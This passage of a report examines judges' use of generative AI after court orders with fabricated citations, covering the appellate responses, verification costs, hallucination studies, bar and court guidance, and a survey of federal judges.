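Both judges said that no confidential information had gone into the tools. If so, their chambers met the duty of confidentiality but failed to verify what the tools produced. The 2025 guidelines don't address what a judge should do once an error is public. Both judges removed the faulty text from the docket, saying they did not want people to cite it. Neals's new opinion did include a footnote saying that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, although Grassley's letter had complained that the opinion didn't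 mention the withdrawn decision. The footnote, as Neals quotes it, mentions neither the false quotations nor AI. A marked correction, with the original still available, would have served readers better, and the judges could still have warned people not to cite the original.

### The Georgia divorce order

In the third failure, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had prepared the order, as is common in many state courts. On 30 June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order (canceled its legal effect) and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court suspected that the lawyer's filings came from generative AI, but it did not find that the judge or the judge's staff had used any.

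Dixon and colleagues say that the judge's work product must always be verified "when AI or GenAI is used". Read as a rule about the court's own use of AI, this would not have caught the fake citations in the Georgia order, because as far as the judge knew, nobody had used AI. The preceding sentence in the guidelines makes judges responsible for anything produced in their name, which covers the order but doesn't tell them to check it. The list of potential uses allows judges to use GenAI to find misstated law in the parties' filings, but doesn't require them to. A better rule would require someone in chambers to check every citation in every order, whoever or whatever wrote it.

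### The Fifth Circuit takes the Mississippi case away

Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked parts of the DEI law until a final ruling. Mississippi appealed to the federal Fifth Circuit. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the court told the lawyers to be ready to discuss whether a different judge should take over. At the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, accepted that the errors were serious but said that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order.

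McDuff's reply is the best defense available to a judge in this position, and it may be true. Neals reached the same result after the false material was removed. But a reader of the order can't tell whether McDuff is right. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reported that one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that invented citations had not swayed the decision. It is hard to be confident of that when an order justifies emergency relief with cancellations for which there was no evidence, even if the judge had independent reasons.

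On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the chief judge of Wingate's district to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith wrote in the opinion of "extraordinarily grave errors". *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) quotes more of the opinion, in which Smith called the proceedings "a botch job" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". Smith also wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the governing law. In a footnote he said the panel was lucky that the state had filed a copy of the original order, because Wingate had removed the original from public view.

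The remark about an AI agent is a jibe, not a finding. The opinion relies on Wingate's own account of how the errors arose, in which a clerk used a search tool on an early draft. The decision also rests on the majority's view that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. The opinion therefore doesn't establish that the fabrications alone would have led the court to take the case from him. The majority spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the law, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined Smith's opinion, while Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and reassigned the case.

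### Whether checking cancels the time saved

A judge may wonder whether an AI tool is useful if a human has to check everything it produces. Rodriguez has estimated that a law clerk takes 30 to 60 minutes to write a chronology of a case. In a hypothetical example, a clerk takes 45 minutes, the midpoint of that range, and a tool writes a chronology with 40 entries in one minute.

| Way of checking the 40 entries (illustrative) | Time per entry | Total, with one minute to generate | Saved out of 45 minutes |
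|---|---|---|---|
| Find each document and search it for the passage | 60 seconds | 41 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Click a link that opens the passage | 15 seconds | 11 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Click the links, then spend 10 minutes looking for missing events | 15 seconds | 21 minutes | 24 minutes |

With these numbers, the tool saves time only if checking an entry takes less than 66 seconds. The objection therefore applies to a chatbot that gives no sources, but mostly not to a tool that links each statement to its source page. The comparison is also slightly biased against the tool, because a careful judge would check a clerk's chronology too.

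Spot checks save time but are likely to miss rare errors. If each of the 40 entries has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. If exactly one is wrong, a random check of ten entries will find it only a quarter of the time.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested the AI legal research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, offered in 2024, and found that they hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave legal research questions to three legal tools and ChatGPT, which scored between 74 and 78 percent overall. Lawyers who answered the same questions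 scored 69 percent. The two studies measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the tools improved, but the later one casts doubt on the assumption that working without AI is safer. Judges still need to check the tools' answers, since even a score of 78 percent leaves a lot to correct.

### What "solely responsible" means in practice

Dixon and colleagues write that judges "remain solely responsible for their decisions", but they attach no penalty to that responsibility. A higher court can reverse or vacate a judge's ruling and, rarely, reassign the case. The judge's reputation also suffers, as Wingate's did in a published opinion and the national press. Robinson notes that lawyers who file invented citations risk fines and referral to the bar. The Fifth Circuit, however, did not sanction Wingate.

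A litigant who sues the judge for damages will almost certainly lose. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), a man claimed that a Nevada state judge had let AI decide his case entirely. He argued that the result was not a judge's ruling and that she had no jurisdiction to delegate the whole decision. Federal judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*. Judges are immune from civil liability unless they act in a nonjudicial role or without any jurisdiction, and deciding a pending case is ordinary judicial work. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would allow it.

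Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it follows old doctrine. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that a judge was immune from suit for approving the sterilization of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Given that precedent, a judge who issues an AI draft without reading it is unlikely to be liable for damages. Immunity from lawsuits does not, however, protect judges from misconduct proceedings.

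Much of the harm from these errors falls on people other than the judge. Wingate and Neals both took action over the conduct of the junior staff involved. In Georgia, the wife had to appeal to overturn an order based on invented cases. The Mississippi plaintiffs lost their injunction, and the state can enforce the law again while they argue their case before a new judge.

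## How courts, judges and critics have responded

The guidelines had been available for five months when Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders in July 2025. It is unclear whether anyone in either chambers had read the guidelines. The legal press noticed them and the State Bar of Texas reused them, but there is very little evidence on whether they changed what judges do.

### Notice and reuse

LawNext's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025) reported on the guidelines the month they came out. EDRM, an organization for e-discovery professionals, republished Dixon and colleagues' text with permission. The 2026 guide got similar attention, for instance in Law360's *How Judges Can Face 'Fear Of The Unknown' In Using AI*. Lawyers who follow legal technology could easily have heard of the guidelines through such coverage, but it is little evidence of whether judges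 who don't follow the field had heard of them.

The clearest case of reuse is in Texas, where the state bar's resource site, Texas Bar Practice, turned the guidelines into two handouts and credited the source. *Responsible AI Use for Judges* repeats most of the text almost word for word, but with one damaging error. The original warns that GenAI tools "are not always trained on non-copyrighted or authoritative legal sources". The Texas version omits "are not always", so it says the tools may be trained on such sources, which sounds like reassurance.

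The other handout, Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025), has a bigger problem because it leaves out most of the conditions on the uses it lists. It lists all fourteen uses "subject to the considerations set forth above", a phrase copied from the guidelines, where those considerations include human verification, confidentiality and great caution about bail and sentencing. Above its own list, the handout has only a general paragraph about judicial independence and competence and a note that the list is not exhaustive.

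The Texas bar had earlier asked Rodriguez to join its AI task force, so Texas is also not a fully independent adopter. The guide in which Schlegel cites the guidelines is not fully independent either, because he helped write them.

No court policy seems to name the guidelines as a source, although several courts wrote policies soon afterwards. California's Judicial Council approved its rules on 18 July 2025 (Clough, *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*, 2025). *AI Task Force Workstreams* (California Courts, 2025) describes a template that covers judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, and a court may prohibit GenAI entirely. That October, New York's court system issued a seven-page interim policy that applies to all its judges and staff (Law360, *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*). Unlike the guidelines, both states' texts are binding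 on courts or their employees.

### The federal interim guidance

The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges and staff on 31 July 2025. They have not published it and declined to share it with reporters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). The best public account of it is a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The table compares the guidelines with the letter's description of the interim guidance.

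| Point | 2025 guidelines | Interim guidance, as the letter describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Only judges hold judicial authority, and AI must not replace their judgment | Cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases |
| Verification | A human must always verify the output | Recommends that users review and independently verify all output |
| Disclosure | Local rules may require it | Users should consider whether to disclose, to whom, and whether disclosure fits their other duties |
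| Novel legal questions | Not mentioned | Recommends extreme caution |
| Accountability | Judges are solely responsible for their decisions | Covers users and also those who approve the use of AI |
| Permitted tasks | Fourteen examples | Courts should consider defining tasks for locally approved tools |

The 2025 guidelines and the official interim guidance agree on delegation and verification, though the guidelines, which were privately written, use "must" where the interim guidance makes recommendations. The interim guidance goes slightly further on disclosure.

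The warning about novel legal questions fills a gap in the guidelines by Dixon and colleagues, which allow AI for legal research on the same conditions whether the question is routine or new. A judge can check an AI answer about settled law against the leading cases. But if no court has decided the point, the conclusion may be debatable even when every citation is accurate, so checking the citations offers much less protection.

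The Administrative Office calls the interim guidance "general, non-technical" and not exhaustive, and Dixon and colleagues describe their guidelines in the same terms. The guidelines came first, so the wording could have been borrowed from them. But these are common phrases, and any group of judges starting from the codes of judicial conduct would probably have arrived at similar advice on delegation and verification.

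An author's membership in the federal judiciary's AI task force, which developed the interim guidance, would be better evidence of influence. The task force consists of judges, court executives and staff from the federal courts. Of the six authors, only Goddard and Rodriguez are federal judges. Neither seems to have been publicly identified as a member, and the letter gives no names.

The Administrative Office described the interim guidance as "temporary guideposts" until something more permanent was ready. No permanent guidance appears to have followed by early December 2026. In September, appeals judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the task force, said that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance. He expected more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026),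 a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

Federal courts are already using AI without waiting for permanent guidance. Thomas said his court, the Ninth Circuit, uses it to convert handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers brought 49 percent of that court's appeals in the previous year, and many of them write by hand. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check whether appeal documents meet their formatting and procedural rules. If a document fails, the clerk's office tells the party to correct and refile it. These uses resemble the administrative and accessibility items on the 2025 list, but courts could easily have thought of them without it.

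### What federal judges say they do

The best data on federal judges' use of AI come from a survey that Rodriguez co-wrote, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025, the team emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Only the team's Northwestern University researchers saw the raw responses, so Rodriguez did not learn how individual colleagues had answered.

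| Answer | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Has used at least one listed AI tool in judicial work | 61.6% |
| Uses one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
| Has never used one | 38.4% |
| Permits or encourages AI use in chambers | 33.3% |
| Discourages it without a formal ban | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibits it | 20.4% |
| Has no official policy | 24.1% |
| Court administration offered no AI training | 45.5% |

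The 61.6 percent figure is uncertain because 51 percent of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" in a later question. Fifteen of those judges had earlier reported using a listed tool, three of them every week. Some may not have thought of the AI features in Westlaw, the most widely used product on the list, as AI. The share of judges who use AI is therefore either about half or a little over 60 percent, depending on the question.

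The figures on chambers policy are similarly unclear, because two chambers with opposite policies may use AI in much the same way. One judge formally prohibits AI but lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Another permits and encourages AI but has a firm rule against using it to write any part of an order.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent. Only two of the 110 judges who answered said they use AI to draft documents they file in cases, and two said they use it to "make decisions". The guidelines clearly rule out using AI to make decisions. But the questionnaire didn't define the phrase, and with only two such answers, it's plausible that the judges ticked it by mistake.

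The survey's low response rate is a bigger concern than its sampling error. Jaitley and colleagues put the margin of error at 9 percentage points either way for an answer that half the judges gave. That calculation assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not, and nearly four in five did not reply. If judges who use AI were twice as likely to reply as judges who don't, the true share of users would be about 45 percent. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they preferred to keep their use quiet, the share would be about 76 percent. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support conclusions about their courts. The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the judges in the United States.

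Bankruptcy judges appeared more open to AI than district judges such as Rodriguez, though the differences are suggestive at best. About 32 percent of bankruptcy judges used AI at least weekly, and 7 percent formally prohibited it in chambers. Among district judges, 14 percent used it at least weekly and 26 percent formally prohibited it.

The questionnaire had no question about the guidelines. This was a missed opportunity, since one person who helped write them was on the team and a single question would have shown how many judges had read them. No judge mentions them in the published comments. One who was very optimistic about AI wrote of "a real need for clear guidelines, training and oversight", ten months after Dixon and colleagues had published theirs. The faulty court orders, by contrast, affected at least one judge, who wrote that they had stopped exploring the technology because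 of recent cases in which colleagues put AI errors into their opinions.

### Who should set the rules

Rodriguez said in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. He broadly favors letting judges choose their own tools, arguing that a public that trusts judges with grave decisions can trust them with this one too.

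This argument is weaker than it seems. People trust judges to send defendants to prison, but judges must also hear both sides, follow rules of evidence and face appeals. A rule that someone must check every citation would be consistent with those constraints. Rodriguez also sets firm rules for his own staff, who must clear every new AI tool with him, run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features and analyze AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, according to Bloomberg Government. So he accepts that chambers need rules, and the dispute is mostly about who should write them.

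His practical argument, that slow rulings also hurt people, is stronger. He told Bloomberg Government that AI could have cut the work on his Texas election findings from ten months to two. This is only his estimate, but even half that saving would matter to parties waiting for a ruling. He mainly wants help from court administrators, and told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" in vetting AI platforms and training judges. In early 2026 he, Schlegel and the Colorado magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, where judges train and ask each other questions. About 350 judges had joined by June. In the survey, roughly three-quarters of the judges who had been offered training attended it, which suggests that judges want this kind of help.

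Some judges' individual discretion over AI use is limited in practice. Several said in the survey that they had no approved AI tools, and one wanted to use the AI in Lexis or Westlaw but was not yet allowed to. When an IT department withholds a product, it in effect makes a binding rule, usually without publishing its reasons.

In an October 2025 speech, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley urged every judge to adopt formal measures against AI misuse and the judiciary's leaders to issue "decisive and meaningful guidance" quickly. He said Congress would step in if the courts did not fix the problem. He accepted that AI may have some role in preliminary legal research and did not ask for a ban.

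Grassley's best point is that a poor litigant without a lawyer might never discover errors like those in the two cases. In Mississippi and New Jersey, well-resourced parties noticed the errors and had lawyers who could challenge them. Leaving AI use to each judge's discretion does not adequately address this problem, because a judge who chooses badly may never learn of it, and neither may anyone else.

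A defender of discretion can reply that a formal rule might not have helped, since Neals had already banned GenAI for research and drafting when his intern used ChatGPT. Formal rules also take time. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a judicial rulemaking effort delayed by worries about burdening litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. That effort may concern AI evidence at trial more than work in chambers, but a rule for chambers would face the same difficulty in defining AI. And the example Grassley praised in his speech, a New York judge's order on disclosing AI use and checking filings, binds only the lawyers who appear before that judge.

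Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, objects to judges using AI, arguing that they should not gamble on a technology known to hallucinate. One reply is that people working without AI also make mistakes, as the Vals AI test showed. Posner's argument is stronger as a point about who bears the risk, because the judge saves time while the parties, who never agreed to the risk, suffer if the judge misses an error. The reply also assumes that judges check the AI's output. One judge in the survey, with between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, doubted that they would spot invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. Judges with caseloads that large may have the least time to verify AI output, although they have the most to gain from using it.

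Supporters of AI often attribute bans to unfamiliarity. Goddard told Bloomberg Government that it is best "to run towards technology, not away from it". Braswell, in *Judges On AI*, writes that judges cannot contain AI without understanding it, and will not understand it if they never use it. Unfamiliarity may explain many judges' bans, but not all. One judge who responded to a survey let law clerks try CoCounsel, a legal AI product from Thomson Reuters. The team then agreed that the risks for research and decisions outweighed the benefits, and the judge prohibited those uses.

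Other judges worry that people who stop doing legal work themselves will lose their skills. One wrote that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030, and another that judges and clerks need regular research and analysis to keep their critical thinking sharp. Checking AI output does not resolve this concern, which would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake. Checking also requires the same skills that these judges fear people will lose. The guidelines call for judges to stay proficient in using AI, but include nothing specific about staying able to work without it.

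Scholarly criticism of the guidelines is hard to find, as academic work tends to address judicial AI in general. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) offers the most useful comparison for this dispute, contrasting the cautious, fragmented American approach with Brazil's, where a central body regulates AI for the whole judiciary. Brazil prohibits some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, served on the working group that prepared the rules on generative AI. Brazil's example weakens the claim that the technology moves too fast for binding rules, but its approach is harder to copy in the United States, where no single body governs both federal and state courts.

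Goddard and Thumma discussed the subject again on a judges' panel at a conference held by Everlaw, which sells AI tools to litigators. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that Goddard welcomed the growing number of judges who want to learn to use AI. Thumma said that "a tide is rising" of curious colleagues, though some still wish GenAI did not exist. He also stressed the need to set expectations on an intern's first day, and recalled an intern who had casually mentioned sharing her courtroom experience with her online followers. The third panelist, Missouri magistrate judge Willie Epps, said he now reviews his clerks' drafts far more critically because they use AI.

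Thumma also said that Arizona had recently surveyed its trial and appeals judges on how they use AI and what guidance they still need. He hopes other states will do the same. If such surveys include a question about whether judges have read the guidelines, they could begin to show whether the guidelines have had any effect.
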